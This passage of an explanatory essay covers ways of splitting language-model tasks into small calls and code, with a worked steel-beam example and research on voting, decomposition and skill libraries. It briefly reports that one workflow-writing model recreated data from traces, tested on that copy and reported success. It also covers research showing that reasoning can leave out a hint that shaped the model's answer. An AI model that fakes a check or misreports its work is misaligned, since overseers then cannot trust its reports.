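In the second round, the engineer splits the beam task into six calls: read the brief, choose the load cases (the arrangements of load that the beam must withstand), check bending, check deflection, search the catalogue, and write the recommendation. Each call gets an interface that defines its inputs and outputs. The bending call, for example, takes a span in metres and a load in kilonewtons per metre. It returns the largest bending moment in kilonewton-metres and the smallest acceptable section modulus, a measure of how well a shape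 resists bending stress, in cubic centimetres.

An interface can also limit what a model can answer. García-Carrasco and colleagues sort steps by what they return: a value that code computes, a choice from a list of options, or free text. An answer that isn't on the list stops the run, and free text never determines which step comes next. The call that reads the beam brief could report the supports by choosing from "simply supported", "cantilever", "continuous" and "none of these". The last option means the model doesn't have to put an unusual beam in a category that doesn't fit.

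The engineer can now see that the bending call returned 45 kNm and compare that with a hand calculation. Each call is still opaque, and a correct moment for this beam doesn't guarantee a correct one for the next, so she has to check every run. Being able to check each step also doesn't establish whether six small calls make fewer mistakes than one large call.

### Moving the calculations into code

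Engineers already have standard methods for three of the six calls. For a uniform load *w* on a span *L*, the largest bending moment is *wL*²/8, which here is 10 × 6²/8 = 45 kNm. Dividing this moment by 165 MPa gives a minimum section modulus of 273 cm³. The deflection at mid-span is 5*wL*⁴/(384*EI*), where *E* is the stiffness of steel and *I*, the second moment of area, measures how much the section's shape contributes to the beam's stiffness. The deflection limit δ is 6,000/360 = 16.7 mm. With *E* at 200 GPa, *I* must be at least 5*wL*⁴/(384*E*δ), or about 5,060 cm⁴. The catalogue search keeps every section that meets both minimums and returns the lightest.

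STAD's *Technical data of sections IPE* and Murray Steel Products' *IPE narrow flange beams* both give the IPE 240 a section modulus of 324 cm³ and a second moment of area of 3,892 cm⁴. The IPE 240 passes the bending check but would sag 21.7 mm. The IPE 270, at 429 cm³ and 5,790 cm⁴, passes both checks and would sag 14.6 mm. British Steel's *IPE datasheet* (2026) gives the same section moduli and a mass of 36.1 kg per metre for the IPE 270.

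Moving calculations out of the model can make them much more accurate. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, to find the support forces on simple beams, with 500 attempts at each problem. On simply supported beams, its average accuracy was between 73 and 94 per cent, depending on the type of load. Some mistakes were conceptual, such as splitting a load equally between two supports when it was directly over one of them. When the same model instead wrote code for a structural-analysis program, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent. Current models rarely get such easy calculations wrong, so the bigger benefit today is that a person can check the calculation once for all spans and loads.

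Before switching over, the engineer runs the old calls and the new code on the same inputs, including unusual ones such as a very short span. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compared totals when it should have compared percentage growth. Both methods gave the same answer on that run's data, so the automatic grader accepted it. Written instructions based on the run repeated the mistake, and later runs were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for an agent without instructions. The mistake was discovered when a model planned a replacement program using the original form of the request as well as the run.

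A comparison can also appear to succeed without testing anything. In an early trial by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the model writing the workflow recreated the data it had seen in the traces, ran the workflow on that copy and reported success. The researchers then required every value to come from the live system.

The beam code therefore needs some tests that don't depend on the model's old answers. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that tests its analysis program on ten standard cases, using exact solutions where they exist. The system also checks finished designs against fixed limits, including a deflection limit of *L*/250 for a simply supported beam. The IPE 240 would pass under that limit, so two error-free programs with different limits could choose different beams.

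Writing the task as code exposes other choices like this. STAD also lists the IPE A 270, a lighter version at 30.7 kg per metre, with a second moment of area of 4,917 cm⁴. It fails the deflection check here, but it passes if *E* is 210 GPa, the value European engineers commonly use, because the requirement drops to about 4,820 cm⁴. It would fail again if the 10 kN/m did not include the beam's own weight. A model that answers in one call can make all these choices without anyone noticing. In code, a reviewer can see and question the stiffness, the deflection limit and the list of sections to search.

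After the third round, the engineer can check the bending, deflection and catalogue steps by reading perhaps a page of code. She can't tell from the code whether the client meant 6 m and 10 kN/m. A model still writes the recommendation and could name the wrong section.

### What the engineer signs

In the fourth round, a fixed template replaces the call that writes the recommendation. The model now only reads the brief and chooses the load cases, and the output is a table.

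| Item | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 6 m | Model, quoting "spans 6 m" |
| Supports | Simply supported | Model, from a list |
| Load | 10 kN/m, own weight included | Model, quoting "10 kN/m in total" |
| Load case | Full load along the whole span | Model, from a list |
| Stress limit, stiffness, deflection limit | 165 MPa, 200 GPa, *L*/360 | Firm's rules |
| Section modulus | 273 cm³ needed, 429 cm³ provided | Code |
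| Second moment of area | 5,060 cm⁴ needed, 5,790 cm⁴ provided | Code |
| Chosen section | IPE 270 | Code |

The firm keeps a separate record of the calls that remain. It should be specific enough for someone to argue with.

| Remaining model call | Why a model does it | A harmful error | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the brief | Clients describe beams in their own words | Reading a load per square metre as a load per metre | A form that clients fill in |
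| Choose the load cases | Some briefs mention unusual loads, such as a water tank | Leaving out a heavy load at mid-span | A table of rules for common types of building |

Suppose the client actually wrote 10 kN per square metre and the beams are 3 m apart. Each beam then carries 30 kN/m, and the stress in the IPE 270 is about 315 MPa, nearly twice what the firm allows. All the code would still be correct. The engineer has a good chance of catching the mistake only if the client's words appear beside the number.

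Sabouri and colleagues also ended up using model calls mostly to interpret incoming text. In the programs they wrote for 120 data-analysis tasks, 49 of the 69 model calls turned parts of a request into values that code could use, and the other 20 phrased the reply. Rules had replaced the model for every judgement in between, which is easier in data analysis than in work where people disagree about the right answer. For 37 of the 49 input calls, the program could reuse a stored answer if a stated condition held, and an average run made only 1.5 model calls.

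They recommend testing the code and the model calls separately. The code gets ordinary software tests, while a model call has to be run repeatedly because its answers can vary. The connection between them needs tests too, because the code must handle any value the call is allowed to return. For the beam, that means passing "none of these" to the code and checking that it stops without choosing a section.

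The call that reads the brief deserves the most scrutiny. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), the older model GPT-5.2 wrote valid commands for analysing building frames but misunderstood the descriptions of the frames. In one case it placed a beam from the leftmost column to the rightmost, although the second bay had fewer storeys. Analysis software will run commands containing a mistake like that without reporting an error.

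Some briefs describe a beam that can't work. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all six impossible beams in one set, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected between two and five, depending on the set-up. With only six problems, a perfect score is compatible with a true rejection rate as low as 61 per cent. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) found that on 14 of 30 flawed problems, Claude Sonnet 5 ran the check that exposed the flaw but still drew the wrong conclusion. The beam interface should therefore include "impossible as stated" among its answers, and the code should test for contradictions independently of the model.

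The Institution of Structural Engineers advises engineers to treat a model's work as if a graduate had produced it. Someone checking a graduate's beam design would want to know what the graduate had assumed, and the top half of the table gives the model's assumptions.

### Making the record binding

A record of the remaining calls is useful only if something keeps it accurate, and Conjecture's plan for marking opaque computation included no mechanism for that. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a modest form of such enforcement.

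The engineers wanted to turn operators' shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew. When one model call wrote the whole summary, the format was always valid, but no summary had content in all the required sections. So the engineers spent a few hours listing every output field in a spreadsheet and checking whether its value was already in the log. For more than half the fields, it was. Code now copies those fields, which include timestamps, severity levels and the operator's descriptions. The model classifies events and decides which section each belongs in.

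The spreadsheet became a registry that marks each field as copied or as needing a model. When code assembles the summary, it takes copied fields only from the log. If the model has returned a different value for one of them, the code ignores that value and records the attempt. As a similar safeguard, the software of García-Carrasco and colleagues contacts a model only at workflow steps that declare a model call, so a reader can find those steps before anything runs.

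Microsoft's results also show why the loop needs more than one pass. After the first split, only 47 per cent of summaries met the requirements. Every failure came from a shift in which the operator had logged no system conditions, and the software couldn't distinguish a quiet shift from a missing section. The engineers changed the code to record what it had examined and that it had found nothing. Compliance rose to 73 per cent and, after further fixes, to 100 per cent.

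That is a real improvement in a narrow measure. Compliance meant that the required sections were present, which code can guarantee by filling them in, not that the model had classified the events correctly. The engineers also used 15 synthetic logs, not real ones. The number of model calls rose from one to two even though the model was doing much less, so the number of calls is a poor measure of progress.

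The engineers departed from the loop only by taking the parts from the required output instead of searching traces for them. This seems a sensible shortcut for any task whose output is a form.

### What to replace first

The best steps to move from a model into code run often, do serious harm when they go wrong, and are easy to specify. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account from the company Imprint, describes a small example. Colleagues posted pull requests in a chat channel, and a model marked the merged ones. Sometimes it marked an unmerged one, and then nobody looked at it. The task met all three conditions because the channel was in regular use, a false mark defeated the task's purpose, and GitHub already stores the status of every pull request. The company replaced the model with a short script. Imprint still starts every workflow with a model and rewrites it as code only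 if the model proves unreliable or slow.

When the three considerations conflict, a team can make a rough estimate of each call's priority by multiplying the number of runs per year by the chance of an error and the harm an error does, then dividing by the hours needed to specify, write and check a replacement. The six beam calls all run once per beam, so frequency doesn't affect their order. The catalogue search goes first because a mistake in it could put an unsafe beam in a building, and because it can be specified in one sentence. The bending and deflection checks follow closely.

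Misreading the brief could do the most harm, but this step is so hard to specify that it gets broken down last. Readers saw the same weakness in Conjecture's roadmap. A team can reduce the problem by having a person check each dangerous call from the start. For example, the engineer can ask the model to quote the client's words beside each number before she has any of the beam code.

García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to recover the cost of building a workflow. They divide that cost, *C*, by the saving on each run, *a* − *r*, where *a* is the cost of running the agent and *r* is the cost of running the workflow. Building a workflow cost between $0.063 and $0.126, including the traces, and 31 to 50 runs recovered that cost. The workflows solved all 30 test tasks, while the agent solved 29, and each workflow run cost about a hundredth as much as an agent run.

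But those costs don't include having someone read the model-written code. If an engineer spent an hour on each workflow at $100 an hour, the break-even point would rise to between 24,000 and 65,000 runs. A firm that wants to trust its beams would do better to apply the same formula to checking time. Suppose the engineer needs two hours to check the code, ten minutes to check each one-call answer and two minutes to check each table. She would then break even on time after 120/(10 − 2) = 15 beams.

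### When to stop

Replacement should stop where the team can't say what the correct behaviour is. El Yadouni and Li's system declined to build a workflow for applying a to-do list of songs to a playlist because the traces didn't record whether the agent had added or removed the songs, and more traces of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

Traces also can't show what would have worked besides what the model did. El Yadouni and Li claimed that a payment task needed two ways of finding the recipient, because both appeared in the traces. They withdrew the claim after running the task and finding that one way was enough. Similarly, if every past answer came from the standard IPE range, the traces can't show whether a lighter section would have passed.

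Code that reads free text is another good place to stop, or at least hesitate. A pattern that looks for "6 m" will miss "six metres between the walls". The workflows that García-Carrasco and colleagues built from one trace failed partly because their code fitted the wording of a single request. With more traces, some versions handled the same sentence with code, some with a choice from a list and some with a free-text call, and all of them passed. The available evidence therefore affects where the boundary falls, and a team may reasonably move it later.

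Teams seem to differ widely in how much work they leave to the model. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) began by giving every task to a model, and six months later 65 per cent of the steps in his workflows ran as ordinary code. By his count, 29 per cent of the workflows, such as email routing, used no model, while 14 per cent remained entirely with the model. Salesforce moved its Agentforce product to a mixture of fixed code and model reasoning in February 2026. Its earlier agents had no record of which mandatory steps a user had completed, and sometimes returned to a finished one. These accounts are useful evidence that the approach is practical, but weaker evidence that it makes systems safer, since Tunguz counts steps rather than errors and Salesforce is describing its own product.

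Before she stops breaking down the calls, the engineer should test how much the design depends on each remaining one by changing its answer and seeing whether the design still works. Adding the beam's own weight to the 10 kN/m raises the required second moment of area to about 5,240 cm⁴, and the IPE 270 still passes. Changing "simply supported" to "cantilever" quadruples the bending moment to 180 kNm, and the IPE 270 fails badly. On this job, she can leave the beam's own weight to the model, but she should confirm the supports herself.

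## Do small steps keep the answers right?

Splitting the beam task into six calls let the engineer check each step, but it also meant that a mistake could happen at any of the six. If each call is right with probability *p* and the design needs all *n* calls to be right, they all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Six calls that are each right 99 per cent of the time give a correct beam 94 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single call that is right 95 per cent of the time. A chain of 100 calls, each right 99 per cent of the time, succeeds only 37 per cent of the time.

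Splitting alone therefore doesn't make answers more accurate. It helps if a model does better on a small piece than on the same piece inside a large task, or if something catches mistakes between the pieces. An early experiment, described in EleutherAI's *factored cognition*, tested splitting without any checking. It gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 15 per cent of problems right when it answered directly and 66 per cent when it worked in steps. With three levels, those figures fell to 2 per cent and 17 per cent. Working in steps was far better at every depth, but by the third level most answers were still wrong.

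### Voting on every step

One way to catch mistakes is to ask a model for the same step several times and stop when one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability *p*, the probability of choosing the right answer is 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). To derive this, we can pair each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead with the sequence in which every vote is swapped, which ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the odds of choosing the right answer are the odds for a single vote raised to the power *k*.

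When *p* is 0.99, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. A lead of three votes raises the odds to about 970,000 to 1, which over a million steps means about one expected mistake and a 36 per cent chance of having none. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of having no mistakes to 99 per cent. Long tasks therefore need few extra votes, provided that single votes are already reliable.

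| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed for a 90% chance of a million perfect steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |

If one vote is right less than half the time, a longer vote makes the result worse.

Voting is another reason to make the pieces small. If one call has to carry out a thousand steps, each right 99 per cent of the time, it gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so getting a few matching correct answers could take a very long time. When each call does only one step, matching correct answers appear almost immediately.

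### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Earlier reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. Accumulated mistakes may not be the only cause. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that models wrote less as the puzzle grew, and interprets this as the models giving up on solutions that wouldn't fit within the length limit.

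Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that was already dated. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. They ran a trial on 10,000 random steps to estimate the error rate and choose a lead of three votes. When they repeated it, no step went wrong both times. The full run then solved the puzzle with no mistakes.

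This puzzle is close to ideal for splitting into small steps. The strategy in the prompt is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each step has one right answer, so a program can count matching votes. All the information a call needs fits in a few lines. The right answer to every step is also known in advance, which made it cheap to measure the error rate before the expensive run.

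A dozen lines of ordinary code would apply the same strategy perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known method, not whether they can find one. On that question, the result is convincing. But the finished system makes more than three million model calls, and an engineer following the loop for the beam would have replaced them all with those dozen lines.

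They also suggest that tiny steps make AI safer, since each call gets little information about the world and people can audit it separately. That is plausible for any one call, but nobody will read a million of them. In practice, a program would have to do the auditing, and someone would have to be able to write down what counts as a good step.

### When the votes are wrong together

The voting formula assumes that every vote is an independent draw and that every step is equally hard. Suppose that on one step out of the million, the model gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the vote gets that step right only 23 per cent of the time, so the whole run has at most a 23 per cent chance of success. Raising the lead to ten cuts that chance to below 2 per cent. A trial on 10,000 random steps would have only a 1 per cent chance of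 including that step.

Meyerson and colleagues found a milder case. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, although nearly all the others finished in three or slightly more. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on this step the model often read the list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These wrong answers recorded the new position in two different ways, so they counted as two candidates and split their votes, which can only have helped the right answer. Extra votes taken afterwards confirmed that the right answer was the most common, but nothing obvious about the position explains why this step was so hard.

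The researchers also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for short ones. Long responses were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. But when the software accepted long responses and repaired their formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two at most that would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding those responses removed some of the excess.

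This is useful and inexpensive, but it catches only mistakes that look odd, so it misses a misreading that is confident and well formatted. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using a mixture of models, which should help as long as the wordings or models don't all lead to the same mistake.

Isolating each step prevents the confusion of a long history, but it also removes the evidence of earlier mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) also gives models one move at a time, on the Towers of Hanoi and on a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, and treats this as a baseline to improve on. Its full title refers to a "no-recovery bottleneck". A call that receives only the current position can't detect that an earlier call moved the wrong disk, since the position may still be legal.

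### Repairing the step that fails

Most tasks don't come with a strategy. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Ought, working on the research assistant Elicit, found the steps themselves. They started with a simple split, ran it on papers for which they knew the correct answers, looked through the traces for the step that failed, repaired that step and repeated the process.

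One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. At first, one model picked the most relevant paragraph and another answered from it. This gave the right yes or no for 71 per cent of 48 test papers and the right description for 25 per cent of 20. The traces showed that in all 14 papers with a wrong yes or no, the first model had failed to pick the paragraph that most clearly mentioned the placebo. With a single opaque call, the team would have had to guess why those answers were wrong.

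They then wrote a split that followed their own reasoning, with steps to list the groups in the trial, describe each one, and check whether any looked like a placebo group. It also ran the same question separately on every paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent on the yes-or-no question and to 65 per cent on the descriptions. But the traces showed that nearly all the improvement on the yes-or-no question came from the paragraph answers. The steps that copied human reasoning added almost nothing, because whenever they identified a possible placebo group, they also led to the conclusion that participants might have guessed which group they were in.

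The team then tried a list of keywords. If a paper contained a phrase such as "open-label", the rule said there was no placebo. Otherwise it looked for the word "placebo". This was right 94 per cent of the time, and its score differed from the elaborate version's by two papers. On descriptions, it was right only 10 per cent of the time. The best component for one half of the task was therefore a few lines that anyone can read, which the team discovered only after building something much more complicated.

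Another task was to find how well patients in each group had kept to their treatment. Accuracy rose from 53 to 77 per cent when the team gave the answering step the correct passages, so much of the error came from choosing passages. Giving one part perfect inputs and measuring how much the final answer improves is a good general test for a split system. The best version reached 70 per cent. Adding steps sometimes made the answers worse. A step that removed redundant passages lowered accuracy on this task from 61 to 54 per cent.

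Much of this gain has probably disappeared, because current models can take in a whole paper in one request. Reppert and colleagues say their splits helped mostly by making better use of long papers, and their main model, text-davinci-002, could take in only a few pages at a time. Splitting the work still helps people locate faults.

### Less accurate, but easier to believe

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues aimed to make a model's written reasoning *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Thinking that never appears in the written steps is a problem for any system meant to be readable, and isolating the steps is one way to limit it.

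A model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions using several methods. In the ordinary method, it wrote out its reasoning and then answered. In another, it wrote sub-questions and answered them, all in a single call. In the fully split version, it answered each sub-question in a separate call that did not include the original question, then combined the answers in a final call.

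To test whether the written reasoning affected the final answer, the researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. They also told the model they thought a certain wrong answer was correct, and measured how much its accuracy fell. The model never mentioned this hint in its reasoning, so any fall meant that the reasoning had left out something that influenced the answer.

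| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in one call | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The wrong hint did the most harm when the model wrote sub-questions in one call, so dividing the text into pieces doesn't protect against influences the model doesn't write down. Keeping the hint out of the calls that answer the sub-questions reduces the harm at least partly. The hint is still in the last call, which may be why some of the harm remains.

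Accuracy fell by about four percentage points, partly because some sub-questions made no sense on their own. The model sometimes generated one, got no useful answer, and repeated it. The planted-mistake test also measures fragility as well as faithfulness. A system that depends on its written steps will go wrong when a step is wrong, which is desirable only if a checker reads the steps.

These numbers come from four sets of questions and one model, which is now very old. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to split questions well might remove the trade-off. Meyerson and colleagues' result shows that separate calls don't have to reduce accuracy when each step is self-contained. It gives little evidence about questions where someone first has to work out the steps.

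### Who finds the split?

Ought first studied factored cognition with people. It built a web app, Mosaic, in which they answered questions by breaking them into smaller ones. In Ought (2018), the organisation also announced Relay, an app with looser rules, to see what strategies people came up with when they didn't have to use questions and answers. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the resulting experiment, relay programming, in which programmers worked on puzzles like those of Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems solved by writing short programs. Each programmer worked for about ten minutes and then left the code and notes for the next.

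Some pieces of work were easy to hand over. In *solving math problems by relay*, a participant recalls a puzzle about prime numbers that needed a fast way of testing whether a number is prime. One person could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Finding a bug in a stranger's half-finished program suits ten-minute turns less well, because the mistake could be anywhere and much of the time goes on reading. The organisers wanted a sense of how difficult this kind of collaboration was and ideas for later experiments, and didn't expect one game to settle whether thinking can be split into parts.

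The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the evidence already pointed the other way. In a self-described rant from 2022, he argued that finding the right way to split a problem is the hard part of most hard problems. He accepted that some splits, such as production lines and markets in interchangeable goods, work extremely well, but he objected that nobody has a general method for finding them. A plan that relies on splitting every problem, and then every sub-problem, can fail if a single piece can't be divided.

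Wentworth relied heavily on the poor record of large organisations, and several readers thought he relied on it too much. One pointed out that companies achieve things that individuals can't, and that adding people brings diminishing returns rather than none. Another argued that much of the waste in organisations comes from people wanting different things, which wouldn't apply to many copies of one model working for the same user. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who broadly shared aims, and that these still had plenty of coordination problems.

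A third reader gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiating stopped. They had already wanted the same thing, but had lacked an easy way to tell each other how risky a choice was. An interface between two parts of an AI system similarly has to pass on the information that the other part needs, and someone has to work out in advance what that information is.

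He also worried about a large tree of assistants in which each one passes questions down and answers up. A persuasive but wrong answer may get passed further up the tree than a correct but dull one. This can happen even if every assistant is honest, because each has to choose what to pass on. Voting wouldn't help much, since an answer that persuades one assistant would probably persuade the others.

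Supporters of factored cognition fairly pointed out that the experiments tested a very weak version of the idea. They used a handful of volunteers with ten minutes each, whereas the idea always called for far more workers, stored solutions and some automation. Disappointing results from small teams wouldn't show that large ones fail, but the small experiments can't count for much in the idea's favour either.

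The later AI experiments mostly do not refute Wentworth's objection. Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already defined the steps, though in a preliminary test they let models choose how to split long multiplication, with votes on each choice. The models scored 100 per cent on five-digit numbers and 95 per cent on six-digit ones, but schoolbooks have long contained good ways to split multiplication. Reppert and colleagues offer better evidence about unfamiliar tasks. In their work, skilled people who had correct answers to compare against first wrote a split that felt natural but barely helped.

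The loop for the beam avoids part of the problem by starting with a model that already does the task, because it is easier to divide a finished solution into steps than an unsolved task. This works only where the model can solve the whole task first, which used to be a severe restriction.

### Long tasks without any splitting

This problem is much less severe now. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurements from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures models by their *time horizon*. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

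Suppose a model has a 27-hour horizon, meaning that it succeeds at half of tasks that long, and its failures are spread evenly over the work. Its chance of getting through any one hour is then 97.5 per cent. Cutting a 27-hour task into 27 one-hour pieces, with nothing else changed, leaves the chance of success at 50 per cent. If the user could have the model repeat each piece until one answer led by two votes, the chance would rise to 98 per cent. But two attempts at an hour of programming rarely produce identical programs, so she would need tests for each piece, and to write them she would have to specify what the piece should do.

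Shorter pieces may not be much easier for the AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. If that also held for pieces of a larger task, splitting a thirty-minute task into ten three-minute pieces would give the AI ten chances to fail, and it would be about as likely to fail at each piece as at the whole task. Beyond thirty minutes, longer tasks were harder, so splitting them could help.

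The horizons are fairly rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis. A 50 per cent success rate is also too low a standard for beams. On the even-failure assumption, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to about 23 minutes at 99 per cent reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no measured figure for 99 per cent, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

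Work inside companies looks harder for AI than the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that time horizons at 80 per cent success are 33 times as long when estimated from METR's scale as in OpenAI's internal figure, and 41 times as long as in Google's. METR's staff also asked models to invent evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have room to improve on messy work, but this is also the work for which people struggle to name the steps or recognise a good step.

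In 2023, Reppert and colleagues wrote that splitting tasks into steps was ahead because models were weak, and that without better tools, systems trained on results would "eventually crush" it on performance. That now seems about right for tasks that take a few hours and have checkable answers. Splitting still improves accuracy on very long runs of well-defined steps and wherever even rare failures matter, and ordinary code could do many of those steps.

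Otherwise the gain depends on someone checking the visible steps. If the beam engineer catches four in five of the mistakes made by her six calls, the design is right 98.8 per cent of the time. To match this with a single call that is right 97 per cent of the time, she would have to catch three in five of its mistakes, which would mean repeating most of the calculation herself.

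## What happens when models write the parts as code?

People already knew how to write code that solves the Towers of Hanoi. For many other tasks nobody has written the code yet, but a model that can do the task can often write a program that does it too. The program then runs without the model.

Systems built on this idea repeat a cycle in which a model proposes a program, a computer runs it, and the model revises it using the error messages and results. If the program passes a check, the system stores it with a description, and later programs can call it. The model's weights never change, so whatever the system has learned is in text files that people can open and edit.

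### Voyager's growing library

The first clear case was an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposed each task based on what the agent was carrying and what was nearby. To make a stone shovel, for example, GPT-4 wrote a short program and the game ran it. If the game's feedback showed that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks, GPT-4 added lines to collect them. A separate GPT-4 call then checked whether the agent had completed the task. If it had, *Voyager* saved the program in its library. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

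An older model, GPT-3.5, described each stored program in words. For a new task, the system retrieved the five programs whose descriptions matched best and put them in GPT-4's prompt, so a new program for making an iron tool could call the stored one for mining ore.

In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Its library of programs made no clear difference to how quickly it made simple tools. Stone tools took 11 rounds with the library and 9 without. Iron tools took 21 rounds with it and 29 without, and only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all four tasks in a new world on its own but completed three of them at least once with the library. There were few runs, but the library's usefulness to another agent is good evidence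 that some of Voyager's skill was in the programs.

GPT-4 still chose the tasks, wrote the programs and judged the results. Removing the judging step cut the number of items found by 73 per cent. GPT-4 also made mistakes when judging, such as not recognising spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. That mistake only wastes time, but wrongly approving a program puts a faulty part into the library, where other programs may come to depend on it.

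In their roadmap for Conjecture, Leahy and Alfour wrote that such a system "crystallizes" its learning into pieces of code. They also looked at the programs from one run. Some were sensible, such as "craftChest.js" and "mineCoalOre.js", but later ones included "catchFiveFishSafely.js", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe.js" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js". The number five and the type of pickaxe should have been inputs to one general mining program.

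Voyager's library accumulated near-copies because Voyager stored a program whenever it completed a task, and no step merged the new program with an older one. This happened even though GPT-4's prompt asked for generic, reusable functions. As a result, someone who finds a mistake in how the agent mines coal has to look for it in every near-copy.

### Making the library shorter

*Library learning* counters the decay by rewriting the whole collection from time to time. It looks for the set of shared functions that minimises the combined length of the library and all the programs after they have been rewritten to use it.

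Suppose five mining programs are each 40 words long, 200 words in total, and differ only in the name of the ore. A shared function that takes the ore as an input might be 42 words long, and each program would then shrink to a four-word call. The total would be 42 + 5 × 4 = 62 words, so the function is well worth having.

The same sum rules out unnecessary functions. Suppose a fragment of *f* words occurs *n* times, a call to it takes *c* words, and defining it takes *d* extra words. Sharing it then saves *n*(*f* − *c*) − (*f* + *d*) words. For a ten-word fragment with three-word calls and two extra words of definition, the saving is −5 words for one use, 2 for two uses and 9 for three. A function that only one program uses makes the total longer, so "mineFiveCoalOresV2" would not remain a separate function unless several programs called it.

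*LILO* (2023) combines this kind of compression with a language model. The model writes programs for a set of tasks, a conventional algorithm called Stitch finds the shared functions that shorten them most, and the model then gives each function a name and a description. On three sets of tasks, LILO solved more than DreamCoder, an earlier library-learning system that used no large language model. The gain was about 33 percentage points on editing text, 20 on drawing shapes and 2 on reasoning about simple scenes. The names and descriptions helped human readers, and they also helped the model use the shared functions better by indicating what each one was for.

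A function can shorten code without representing a meaningful concept, though. For example, the beam code divides a span by 360 to get a deflection limit, and a drawing program divides 360 by the number of sides to get an angle. Compression might find a fragment they share, but it wouldn't make either program easier to understand. Flint's warning that simple isn't the same as short applies here too, so a person still has to reject functions that only make the code shorter.

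A looser method counts how often each kind of step occurs. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) had a model label each step in an agent's recorded reasoning, merge labels that meant the same thing, and turn the five most frequent into named functions, such as one for checking a suspect's alibi. An agent with these functions was right 54 per cent of the time across eight sets of tasks, compared with 44 per cent for the same kind of agent with functions people had designed. It also cost nearly ten times as much, mostly because of one set of tasks about basketball contracts. The method finds good places to split a task, but each function is still a call to a model, so people can't see how it reaches its answer.

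### Searching for better programs

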